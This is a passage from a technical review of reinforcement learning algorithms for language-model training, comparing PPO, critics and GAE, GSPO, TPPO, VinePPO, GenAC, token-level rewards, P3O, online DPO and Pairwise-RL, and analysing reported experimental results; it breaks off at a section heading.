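PPO treats writing as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text with the token added. Writing can also be treated as a bandit problem, which has only one decision. The state is the prompt, the action is the entire response, and the reward follows immediately. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that the bandit fits RLHF better because the reward model doesn't score partial responses and the only randomness comes from the policy's choices. Adding a given token to a text always has the same result.

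Because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, giving every token the same advantage $A$ yields

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=A\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

The update for $T$ separate actions (left) equals the update for one action (right) on every sample, not only on average. This still holds when a program inserts text between the policy's tokens, as in tool use, because the probability of that text doesn't depend on the policy's weights.

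Giving tokens different advantages needn't change the average update either. With KL penalties included, the three tokens of the polite reply to the professor had rewards of −0.02, 0.01 and 1.46, which add up to 1.45. A trajectory-wise update credits every token with 1.45. A token-wise update at $\lambda=1$ credits each token with its own reward plus all later ones, which gives 1.45, 1.47 and 1.46. A token can't affect the penalties on earlier tokens, so those penalties contribute nothing to its average gradient, and leaving them out only removes noise. With $\lambda$ below 1, the penalties on later tokens also count for less.

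A critic at $\lambda=1$ works in a similar way. Suppose the first token of a reply decides whether it will be polite (1.5) or curt (0.3), with equal probability, and the next 99 tokens don't affect the score. With a single baseline of 0.9, all 100 tokens have an advantage of +0.6 if the reply is polite and −0.6 if it is curt, and the updates from the last 99 cancel out only over many samples. A perfect critic predicts 0.9 before the first token and 1.5 or 0.3 after it. The first token still has an advantage of ±0.6, but the others have 0. The average update is the same, with much less noise.

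Without clipping, a token-wise update at $\gamma=\lambda=1$ has the same average as a trajectory-wise one. A critic that predicts well can make the token-wise update less noisy.

### Predicting a score from half a response

The critic has a hard task because it must estimate the final score from an unfinished response. It usually starts as a copy of the reward model, which has only learned to score finished responses. Yuan and colleagues criticise this practice and studied its effect on long mathematical solutions. The critic they criticise starts from a reward model even though the rewards in their study were checkable, 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

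Such a critic gave low values to the early parts of a solution and higher values to later parts, apparently because the early parts looked like incomplete answers. This made the critic's one-step errors mostly positive, and they accumulated in the advantages of the early tokens. Soon after training began, the policy's solutions became much shorter and its accuracy fell. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to favour early tokens.

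This explanation is incomplete, because a prediction that is too low before a token raises the advantage of every choice at that point, including the choice to continue. The advantage of stopping depends on the real reward, while the advantage of continuing, at $\lambda=0.95$, depends mostly on the critic's own later predictions. Suppose the critic predicts −3 throughout an unfinished solution. Stopping immediately with a wrong answer has an advantage of −1 − (−3) = 2. If the policy instead writes 200 more tokens and reaches the correct answer, the choice to continue has an advantage of only about 0.0001, so PPO would reinforce giving up. If the critic started too high, PPO would favour longer solutions for the same reason. Whether PPO favours shorter or longer solutions therefore depends partly on the reward model's arbitrary level.

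Pretraining the critic before PPO prevented the collapse in length. The critic's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues think the critic adjusted to the range of the rewards in the first phase and learned which tokens help in the second. The second phase also mattered, but more pretraining did not always raise accuracy. After 100 steps of PPO, accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, was 20.6 per cent with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150.

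Reward decay is a separate problem. At $\lambda=0.95$, the final reward fades as it passes back through the tokens, exactly as an arbitrary shift does, so the part of the reward that the labellers did determine also weakens. The score gap of 1.2 between the polite and the curt reply would reach the first of 100 tokens as a difference of 0.007. Any other information about the gap has to reach that token through the critic's predictions, and if the critic's training targets use the same $\lambda$, the critic learns about the gap just as slowly.

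On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with responses limited to 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO reached 5.6 per cent on AIME. With a pretrained critic and separate values of $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy, it reached 41.9 per cent, against 35.8 for GRPO, which has no critic. With the critic's $\lambda$ fixed at 1, the policy's own $\lambda$ made a large difference:

| Policy's λ | AIME accuracy |
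|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

The paper also reports a run without separate values of $\lambda$. That run probably had both values at 1, because its scores on AIME and on a science test are identical to those of the last row. If so, the gain from 29.4 to 41.9 shows the benefit of lowering the policy's $\lambda$ once the critic is good, but not what happens with a pretrained critic when both values are 0.95.

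### Taking PPO apart

Ahmadian and colleagues had found the opposite a year earlier, using rewards learned from comparisons. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH) with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Each increase in $\lambda$ raised the reward the policy earned during training.

They suggest that noise might not matter much here because training starts from a fine-tuned language model that already produces roughly the right text, whereas reinforcement learning usually starts from a random policy. After the first token of a response, their Llama model put about 60 per cent of the probability on a single token at each step, and more than 90 per cent on the top 16 of a vocabulary of 32,000. They argue that with so few plausible choices, the gradient is already steady enough, and making it steadier isn't worth the bias a critic introduces.

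The two results on $\lambda$ are compatible. Dialogue replies are tens of tokens long and solutions run to thousands, so solutions have far more noise to remove. Yuan and colleagues also lowered the policy's $\lambda$ only after training the critic carefully. A low $\lambda$ relies on the critic's estimates, so it helps only if they are accurate.

Ahmadian and colleagues then removed clipping for both the policy and the critic, and learning hardly changed. PPO had been clipping less than 5 per cent of the time. They took two gradient steps per batch, and only the second could trigger clipping. Also removing the importance ratio, with $\lambda=1$, if anything improved the results slightly. These changes left a token-wise policy gradient with a critic as its baseline.

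They compared this and PPO with two methods that treat the response as one action. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm from 1992, used the running average of all past rewards as its baseline, and RLOO used the rewards of the other responses sampled for the same prompt. Besides HH, they used the Reddit summarisation data (TL;DR) with Pythia models of 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the results with reference summaries on TL;DR and with the labellers' preferred replies on HH. The table gives win rates in per cent and the average length of the Llama models' replies in tokens.

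| Method | Action | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama | Length, HH Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| Token-wise policy gradient | Token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| REINFORCE | Response | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| RLOO, two samples | Response | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| RLOO, four samples | Response | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |

The paper concludes that modelling partial responses is unnecessary. The best support comes from comparing the second and third rows, whose methods differ only in their baselines and in whether they treat each token or the whole response as an action. REINFORCE is ahead by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of such a difference is about 2 points, so the two methods are hard to tell apart, roughly as the gradient identity predicts. The token-wise method showed no visible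 benefit from its critic and lost little by working token by token.

REINFORCE's baseline is one number for all prompts, so it leaves every prompt-dependent shift $c(x)$ in the update as noise. REINFORCE still matched a method whose critic could in principle learn those shifts. Either the shifts were small in these reward models, or the critic's errors offset the benefit of learning them. RLOO removes the shifts by construction and did clearly better, but it also draws more responses per prompt, which could also explain its lead.

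The largest gap in the table on HH with Llama is the 20 points between PPO and the token-wise policy gradient. Both have a critic and an advantage for every token, so treating tokens as actions can't explain this gap. Clipping had little effect, so $\lambda$ is the likelier cause.

The reply lengths also raise doubts about PPO as a baseline. Its Llama replies averaged 16.5 tokens, about a quarter of the length of RLOO's. Asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model replied in one sentence that it can cause soreness or injury. The other models usually added an explanation or some advice, and GPT-4 was told to pick the more helpful reply. PPO's short replies could be due to a $\lambda$ below 1, which favours short responses when the critic underestimates the final reward, or to poor tuning. PPO's score of 32.0 per cent therefore shows that this run went badly, but not what a well-run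 PPO would have scored.

The learning rates don't seem to have been the problem. Ahmadian and colleagues tried three learning rates for RLOO and only two for PPO, but every run ended up using the same rate, which was in both sets. They didn't check GPT-4's judgments against people's or study whether the policies were exploiting the reward model.

### Ratios for tokens and for responses

Clipping matters in runs that take many steps per batch, and it affects tokens and whole responses differently. The importance ratio of a response is the product of the ratios of its tokens. If every token becomes 1 per cent more likely, each has a ratio of 1.01, but a response of 100 tokens has a ratio of 2.7 and one of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of about 21,000. PPO's usual limit of 1.2 would clip none of these tokens if applied to each token's ratio, but it would clip any response longer than 18 tokens if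 applied to the product.

The ratio of the whole response is the correct weight for a response that an older policy wrote. A per-token ratio corrects for the choice of one token but ignores how likely the new policy would have been to write the text before it. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a trade-off between the per-token ratio, which is biased but has low variance, and the full ratio, which is unbiased but has high variance. It proposes multiplying the per-token ratios up to and including the current token, which also corrects for the text before that token. The final reward still depends on an ending that the old policy wrote, so this weight is exact only if the advantage reflects how the new policy would continue.

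Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, take a different way out. Their algorithm, GSPO, which Alibaba used to train its Qwen3 models, takes the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s(y)=\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T}=\exp\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\rho_t\right)$$

GSPO then clips whole responses according to $s(y)$ and gives all tokens in a response the same weight. Suppose a response has a positive advantage and token ratios of 1.25, 1.1 and 0.9, and the upper clipping limit is 1.2. PPO drops the first token from the gradient and keeps the other two. Clipping on the product of the ratios, which is 1.24, would drop all three. GSPO uses their geometric mean, which is 1.07, so it would keep all three.

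In practice GSPO's limits are much tighter, at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, because averages over long responses vary little. If the token log-ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, their mean over 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.0003. Normalising by length also means that the same limit allows a larger change in the probability of a longer response. At a mean ratio of 1.0004, a response of 100 tokens has become 4 per cent more likely, one of 1,000 tokens 49 per cent more likely, and one of 8,000 tokens about 24 times as likely.

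Zheng and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, argue that the unit an algorithm optimises should match the unit that receives the reward. They also argue that per-token ratios fail because importance sampling needs many samples from each distribution, while training sees only one token from each. However, a single weighted sample is noisy but unbiased, and the noise averages out over a batch. The same objection would also apply to a ratio for a whole response, which rests on one sample of that response. GSPO's ratio isn't an exact correction either, according to *Rethinking Importance Sampling*, because the exponent $1/T$ changes it.

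The experimental case is stronger. Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on checkable rewards, with four gradient updates per batch. GSPO reached higher accuracy than GRPO, which uses per-token ratios, for the same amount of computation, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. After a single update, about 10 per cent of the subnetworks chosen for the same response had changed, so the token ratios fluctuated sharply. GSPO trained properly without the special procedure GRPO needed, which reused the old subnetwork choices.

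The benefit seems to come from clipping whole responses, not from a better importance weight. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports training a model of the same type on mathematics using GSPO's clipping, with and without the importance weight. The learning curves mostly overlapped.

*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that a single ratio per response obscures which tokens deserve credit, and that tight limits can slow learning. The first objection confuses how an algorithm clips with how it assigns credit. GRPO already gives every token in a response the same advantage, so switching to GSPO loses no token-level credit. Zheng and colleagues also describe a variant that keeps the response's ratio but allows a different advantage for each token. An algorithm can therefore clip by response and still assign credit by token, if it has a way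 to work out that credit.

### The case for credit within a response

A single advantage per response gives every token in it the same credit, which is sometimes plainly wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, show a solution that correctly derives $\sin^2 x=0$ and then claims that $x=0$ is the only solution. They sampled many completions from each point and found that the wrong claim reduced the chance of success by 99 percentage points. RLOO or GRPO would penalise the correct step as strongly as the mistake. Enough samples would correct this, because the correct step also appears in solutions that succeed, but generating samples of several thousand tokens takes a lot of compute.

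PPO's critic predicted a rise of 4 points, where a good critic would have registered the drop and assigned credit accordingly. This was typical of the critics that Wang, Li and colleagues tested. They took solutions from five stages of a PPO run, estimated the chance of success at nine points in each by completing it 128 times, and checked whether the critic predicted the direction of each change. It was right 50.3 per cent of the time at the first stage and 45.9 per cent at the last, no better than chance.

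*VinePPO* (2024) therefore replaces the critic with sampling. The policy writes several continuations from a partial solution, and their average reward is used as the partial solution's value. This is possible because a program can resume a text from any point, which can't be done in most physical tasks. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, these estimates were unbiased, unlike the critic's. The method needs much more sampling, however. With 16 continuations and an even chance of success, an estimate still has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, and it covers only one position in one solution.

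VinePPO's experiments used mathematics, but the approach would suit a reward model trained on comparisons unusually well. The continuations are complete responses, so the reward model would never have to score an unfinished one. The values before and after a step would also be average scores for the same prompt, so both would contain $c(x)$, which cancels from their difference on the first batch.

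Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) try to build a better critic in *Bringing Value Models Back*. They argue that an ordinary critic is limited because it reads a partial solution in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and complexity theory suggests that some value functions need more sequential steps than this allows. That result concerns the hardest cases and is weak evidence about typical school mathematics. For more direct evidence, they trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size, to predict one fixed policy's chance of success. The larger critics were about as inaccurate as the small ones.

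Their alternative, GenAC, is a critic that writes out its reasoning and then rates the chance of success from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average success rate, because the value of a partial solution depends on which policy finishes it. GPT-5 was a poor critic even with this information, with a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained for the task. Given two possible next steps, GenAC picked the better one 71 per cent of the time and an ordinary critic 60 per cent. Given eight, they picked the best one 33 and 20 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing.

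The policy improved less. After training on checkable mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 51.9 per cent over six tests with GenAC, 50.4 with PPO and the pretrained critic of Yuan and colleagues, 50.2 with GRPO and 49.9 with RLOO. GenAC kept its lead in repeated runs, but each step took 2.1 times as much computation as a PPO step. Most of the lead came from two of the six tests, and GRPO did slightly better than GenAC on AIME 2025.

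TPPO keeps the ordinary critic's single pass but changes what the critic outputs. When the reward is 1 or 0, the value of a partial solution is its probability of success, and each new token is evidence about the outcome. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\log\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}}-\log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t}=\log\frac{P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t},\ \text{success})}{P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t},\ \text{failure})}$$

A token raises the log-odds of success if it is more common in solutions that succeed than in those that fail. So TPPO's critic outputs one number at each position, adds up the numbers so far and applies the sigmoid to the sum. It learns from the same final outcomes as any other critic.

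Wang, Li and colleagues report that, with eight responses per problem, average accuracy on mathematics rose from 34.6 per cent with PPO to 41.6 with TPPO for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 37.5 to 45.9 for an 8-billion-parameter one. GRPO reached 35.4 and 38.5. It is less clear whether these gains come from better tracking of individual steps. When both critics learned from the same fixed policy with the same loss, TPPO's critic predicted the direction of a change correctly 52.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50.7 for the ordinary critic. During PPO training the difference grew to between 4 and 7 points. Accuracy on the sign of the full advantage improved more, by 15 to 20 points. At $\lambda=1$ an advantage is the final reward minus the current value, so a better overall estimate of the chance of success may explain more of the gain than precise credit for each step. The paper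 appeared in October 2026, and other groups have had little time to test it.

How much a critic helps varies a lot between studies. Yuan and colleagues' critic-based method beat GRPO by 10 points on AIME with responses of up to 16,000 tokens. The same method was only 0.2 points ahead of GRPO on average in Shan and colleagues' experiments, and behind it on AIME 2024. Wang, Li and colleagues found that VAPO, a later method from Yuan's ByteDance team, did worse than GRPO on both models they tested. The studies used different models, data and response lengths, so none of the results disproves another, but an ordinary critic doesn't seem to be reliably better than no critic.

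These results all come from checkable rewards, which suit a critic better than a reward model's scores do. A chance of success means the same thing on every problem, and GenAC can estimate it by looking for mistakes. But GenAC can't work out from a half-written email that the reward model happens to score all replies to this prompt around 6. It would have to learn such levels in training or be given them in its prompt. TPPO's derivation doesn't cover unbounded scores. It would cover a reward such as PAR, the estimated chance of beating one of the supervised model's responses, if a program drew a win or a loss with that probability.

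Short replies may not need such precise credit either. One wrong line can ruin a proof, but a labeller often judges an email by its tone throughout. Of the results covered here, only those of Ahmadian and colleagues compare token-wise and trajectory-wise updates using reward models trained on comparisons, and they show no benefit from a critic.

### Token rewards from comparisons

Another way to assign credit within a response is to learn a reward for each token or segment from the comparisons. The developer trains a model to score every token, adds up the scores for each response, and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the two totals. PPO then receives rewards throughout the response, so it depends less on passing a final score back to earlier tokens. Segment-level reward models score phrases or sentences instead of tokens.

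The labellers still compared only whole responses, so they fixed only the totals. Let $s_t$ be the prompt and the response before token $t$, and let $\Phi$ be any function of such partial responses that is zero for finished ones. Now change every token's reward to

$$r'_t=r_t+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

The added terms cancel in pairs, and the total for each response changes by $-\Phi(x)$, which is the same for all responses to the prompt. For example, suppose the polite reply earns 0.5 for its apology and 1.0 for proposing a new date. Setting $\Phi$ to 0.9 after the apology changes these to 1.4 and 0.1. Every other continuation of that apology also loses 0.9, so we can't tell the two versions of the rewards apart by comparing finished replies.

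Comparisons therefore leave one number, $\Phi$, undetermined for every unfinished response, whereas with a reward for whole responses they leave only one undetermined for every prompt. A critic that has learned to predict $V-\Phi$ cancels the effect of $\Phi$ exactly, for any $\lambda$. Until the critic has learned this, $\Phi$ affects PPO's updates as an unlearned $c(x)$ does, except that its effect can vary from token to token.

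Reinforced Token Optimization, a method published in 2025 by a team that included all four of GenAC's developers, avoids this ambiguity by using DPO. It first trains a policy $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$ on the comparisons and derives each token's reward from

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

The next-token probabilities must sum to one after every partial response, which fixes all the free numbers in the token rewards. If $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$ were the optimal policy for a reward $r$, the token reward $\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$ would equal $\beta\log Z(s_{t+1})-\beta\log Z(s_t)$, where $Z(s)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's completions of $s$. It would then measure how much the token improved the response's prospects, which is what a critic is meant to estimate, and the prompt-dependent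 shift $c(x)$ would cancel.

In practice, a DPO policy is not exactly optimal. Its training data constrain the totals for the labelled responses, but how it divides each total between tokens depends on how the network generalises. Shan and colleagues now prefer value models. They describe learned token rewards, including those derived from preferences, as static evaluators that policies can easily exploit and often generalise poorly. A critic keeps learning as the policy changes, and at $\lambda=1$ its errors add noise without changing the policy's objective. Errors in token rewards change the objective because the rewards no longer add up to the score the response should have received.

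## Updates built from reward differences

P3O samples two responses to every prompt, and the reward enters its update only as the difference between their scores.

### From one response to a pair

For a single prompt, the policy gradient is $\sum_y r(y)\nabla\pi(y)$. (The prompt stays the same throughout, so the formulas leave it out.) Wu and colleagues use the expected reward, $b=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$, as the baseline. Since the probabilities $\pi(y_2)$ sum to one, the reward of $y_1$ can also go inside a sum over $y_2$:

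$$\sum_{y_1}\big(r(y_1)-b\big)\nabla\pi(y_1)=\sum_{y_1,y_2}\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)\,\pi(y_2)\,\nabla\pi(y_1)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)\nabla\log\pi(y_1)\Big]$$

The reward of a second sampled response has taken the place of the expected reward. Both responses come from the same policy, so the formula still holds if $y_1$ and $y_2$ trade places. Averaging the two versions gives the pairwise policy gradient:

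$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi}\left[\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)\,\nabla\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right]$$

Suppose the policy samples the polite reply to the professor, which scores 1.5, and the curt one, which scores 0.3. The update raises the log-odds of the polite reply over the curt one with a weight of 0.6, half the difference between their scores. If the two responses have the same score, the update is zero.

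A prompt-dependent shift cancels from this difference, as it does from the Bradley-Terry loss. P3O counts as invariant in Theorem 2 because no critic has to learn the shift first. In the earlier example with two equally likely replies and a fixed baseline, a shift of 10 meant that it took about 280 samples to reduce the noise to the size of the average update. With P3O, half of all pairs contain both replies and raise the polite reply's logit by 0.6, while the other half contain the same reply twice and leave the logit unchanged. The average update is again 0.3, and the standard error of a single pair is already 0.3, whatever constant we add to the scores.

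A change of scale doesn't cancel. Multiplying all rewards by $a$ multiplies the difference, and so the update, by $a$. If $a > 1$, it also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward, as in PPO. A prompt with score gaps ten times as wide as another's has ten times the influence on the policy, whether or not the labellers' preferences were ten times as strong. P3O also loses its invariance to the shift $c(x)$ if the pipeline first divides all scores by their standard deviation across prompts, because that standard deviation depends on $c(x)$.

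### More than two responses

Wu and colleagues leave the extension to more than two responses to future work, but an older estimator already provides it. The leave-one-out estimator behind RLOO, which Ahmadian and colleagues credit to Kool and colleagues (2019), samples $k$ responses and uses the mean score of the others as the baseline for each:

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[r(y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r(y_j)\Big]\nabla\log\pi(y_i)$$

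With $k=2$, the only other response is the second one, and the sum becomes

$$\frac12\Big[\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)\nabla\log\pi(y_1)+\big(r(y_2)-r(y_1)\big)\nabla\log\pi(y_2)\Big]=\frac12\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)\nabla\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}$$

For $k=2$, the leave-one-out update equals P3O's update without clipping on every pair of fresh samples, not only on average. For larger $k$, grouping the terms by pairs shows that the leave-one-out update is the mean of these P3O updates over all $k(k-1)/2$ pairs.

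Suppose four replies score 1.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and each reply's advantage is its score minus the average of the other three. The best reply's advantage is 1.5 − 0.7 = +0.8, the worst reply's is 0.3 − 1.1 = −0.8, and the middle two have zero. Lambert notes that leaving out a reply's own score keeps the baseline independent of that reply, so the gradient estimate is unbiased. Subtracting the mean of all four scores instead, as GRPO does, gives the best and worst replies advantages of +0.6 and −0.6. With $k$ replies, including a reply's own score multiplies the advantages by $(k-1)/k$, which has the same effect as a lower learning rate.

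Wu and colleagues argue that replacing the critic with a second sample makes the result more stable, but this depends on how accurate the critic is. If a prompt's scores have a variance of $s^2$, the mean of $k-1$ other responses estimates the prompt's true average with a mean squared error of $s^2/(k-1)$. At $\lambda=1$, a critic that predicts only the prompt's average is roughly the better baseline if its mean squared error is smaller than that. With $s=1$, the error is 1 for P3O's single comparison and 0.33 for RLOO with four responses. An otherwise perfect critic that has failed to learn a shift of 0.5 has an error of 0.25, which is lower than both, but if the shift is 2, its error rises to 4. The practical value of invariance therefore depends on how large the unlearned part of $c(x)$ is compared with the spread of scores within a prompt.

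### Several gradient steps on one batch

When P3O takes several steps on the same samples, its update needs the importance ratios of both responses:

$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)\,\rho_1\rho_2\,\nabla\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right],\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}$$

Each $\rho_i$ is the ratio for a whole response. If one response has become 2.7 times as likely and the other 2.7 times less likely, the two ratios cancel and the pair keeps its original weight. If both have become 2.7 times as likely, its weight is about seven times the original.

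Wu and colleagues limit the updates in two ways. The first, P3O-V1, clips each response separately. It treats $A_i=(r(y_i)-r(y_j))\,\rho_j$ as a fixed advantage for response $i$ and applies PPO's clipping rule to $\rho_i$.

The second version, P3O-V2, clips the pair jointly. It measures the change in the log-odds between the two responses since the old policy generated them, $\log\rho_1-\log\rho_2$. When this change exceeds $\varepsilon$ in favour of the higher-scoring response, neither response contributes to the update. The table shows three cases with $\varepsilon=0.2$.

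| Ratio of better response | Ratio of worse response | V1, separate clipping | V2, joint clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.10 | Stops raising the better, still lowers the worse | Continues with both (log-odds moved 0.13) |
| 1.15 | 0.85 | Continues with both | Stops both (log-odds moved 0.30) |
| 3.00 | 3.00 | Stops raising the better, still lowers the worse | Continues with both (log-odds unchanged) |

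In the third case, joint clipping does nothing although the policy has moved a long way, and the product of the ratios gives the pair nine times its original weight. V2 limits changes in the preference between two responses but doesn't limit how far their probabilities move together. (The printed objective for V2 also lacks the factor of ½, so its gradient starts out twice as large as V1's. An optimiser such as Adam would absorb most of this.)

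In each iteration of P3O, the policy generates two responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the program subtracts a KL penalty from each score. P3O then takes its clipped gradient steps, and the updated policy generates the next batch. Training needs three networks instead of PPO's four and doesn't need GAE.

The program must subtract a penalty of $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ for each response, as in the reward that Wu and colleagues give for PPO. The pseudocode instead uses the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, but that is one number per prompt, so it would cancel from the difference just as $c(x)$ does and leave no penalty.

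### Online DPO

Wu and colleagues also ran an online version of DPO, in which the current policy generates both responses and the reward model replaces the labeller. The program labels $y_1$ the winner with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta=r(y_1)-r(y_2)$ is the difference in scores, and applies the DPO loss to the pair. This version is also invariant to reward shifts, because the labels depend only on $\Delta$.

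Online DPO is more closely related to P3O than the two losses suggest. DPO's implicit reward gap between the responses is

$$h=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

Averaged over the two possible labels, the DPO loss is $-\sigma(\Delta)\log\sigma(h)-\sigma(-\Delta)\log\sigma(-h)$. Wu and colleagues recommend using this average in place of a random label, to reduce noise. Both algorithms then change the policy along $\nabla\log(\pi(y_1)/\pi(y_2))$, with different weights:

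$$\text{P3O: }\ \tfrac12\,(\Delta-h)\qquad\qquad\text{online DPO: }\ \beta\,\big(\sigma(\Delta)-\sigma(h)\big)$$

P3O's weight contains $-h$ because of the KL penalties. Both weights are zero when $h=\Delta$, which holds for every pair under the optimal policy. During training, the algorithms treat large reward gaps differently. At the start, when $h=0$, a reward gap of 1.2 gives P3O a weight of 0.6 and online DPO a weight of $0.27\beta$. Increasing the gap to 12 multiplies P3O's weight by ten but less than doubles online DPO's. Neither method is invariant to scale, because doubling the rewards doubles the value of $h$ that the policy has to reach.

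The shift cancels from these updates only if both responses have the same weight in the difference. In *MaPPO*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deliberately make the weights unequal by multiplying the loser's implicit reward by the gap between the two responses' scores. In their example of two correct solutions to a problem about a printer, scored 0.95 and 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap is 0.04. DPO pushes such solutions apart as if one were wrong, and can make both less likely. In one of their examples, DPO lowered the winner's log-probability from −14.3 to −121.5 and the loser's from −43.4 to −443.2, while MaPPO raised the winner's to −10.4. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 30.6 per cent with MaPPO and 18.2 per cent with DPO.

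This change has a theoretical drawback. The implicit reward leaves out the term $\beta\log Z(x)$. That term cancels in DPO, but in MaPPO 96 per cent of it would remain for the printer problem. MaPPO therefore relies on a particular reward level, which the comparisons don't support over any other.

*Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines DPO with PPO's clipping. It multiplies each implicit reward by its own importance ratio, so the same term reappears once the two ratios differ. The experiments compare the method only with DPO and similar offline losses, on models of up to a billion parameters and 400 training pairs per dataset, so they don't show how it would perform against PPO.

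### Winning against a reference answer

An update can use reward differences and still keep the token-level critic, as in ByteDance's Pairwise-RL (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025, *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*). Before PPO starts, the supervised model generates several answers to each prompt, and a reward model selects the best as the reference answer $y^*$. PPO then maximises the estimated probability that a new response beats $y^*$.

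With an ordinary reward model, this probability is $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y^*))$, and $c(x)$ cancels. Pairwise-RL instead uses a language model that takes the prompt and both responses as input and estimates the probability that the first is better. It averages $y$'s probability of being better over both orders, so a response identical to the reference always gets 0.5. The model never scores a response on its own, so its output has no arbitrary offset.

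However, the choice of $y^*$ introduces a new level for each prompt. A mediocre response wins often against a poor reference and rarely against a good one. Xu, Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model with different ways of choosing the reference:

| Reference answer | Overall score |
|---|---|
| One random answer | 39.2 |
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

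Training against the worst of five answers worked better than training against a random one. Xu, Zuo and colleagues' explanation is that a random answer's quality varies more from prompt to prompt, so the same win probability means different things on different prompts. If they are right, differences in reward level between prompts harm PPO even when its critic can learn them. The evidence is weak, though, because the gaps between neighbouring rows are at most a point and the choice of reference answer also changes the reward's scale. When the reference answer is very good or very bad, the sigmoid is nearly flat, so different responses get similar rewards.

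The critic needs the reference $y^*$ as input to predict the win probability well. Adding it raised reasoning scores from 36.8 to 39.5 and coding scores from 15.8 to 18.9. Xu, Zuo and colleagues worried that such a critic would be inconsistent with a policy that doesn't receive $y^*$. This shouldn't be a problem, because $y^*$ is fixed before the policy starts generating, and the critic learns the average result the policy actually gets.

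The critic without access to $y^*$ may have done worse partly because of an arbitrary shift in its targets. It learned from the scores of a second reward model, which was trained only to make the difference between its scores for $y$ and $y^*$ match the judge's win probability, so the level of the scores was left undetermined. In the printed formula, the critic's target uses only the score of $y$. The critic would therefore learn an arbitrary level that the policy's reward doesn't contain, and more training wouldn't correct it. A later passage suggests that the program subtracts the score of $y^*$, which would remove the problem.

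Xu, Zuo and colleagues then compared Pairwise-RL with PPO on a 70-billion-parameter model. The overall score on their internal tests was 50.9 with PPO and 52.3 with Pairwise-RL. On public tests, scores with Pairwise-RL rose from 52.1 to 55.1 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but fell from 47.4 to 45.9 on the programming test LiveCodeBench. The experiment changed both the reward model and the form of the reward. On pairs like those in its training data, the new reward model agreed with labellers 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 65.8 per cent for the ordinary one. Running PPO with $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y^*))$ from the ordinary reward model would have separated the effects of the two changes.

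Xu, Zuo and colleagues also argue that P3O makes poor use of its samples because it can't assign credit to individual tokens. They don't test P3O, so their results show only that reward differences and a token-level critic can work together.

### How P3O did against PPO

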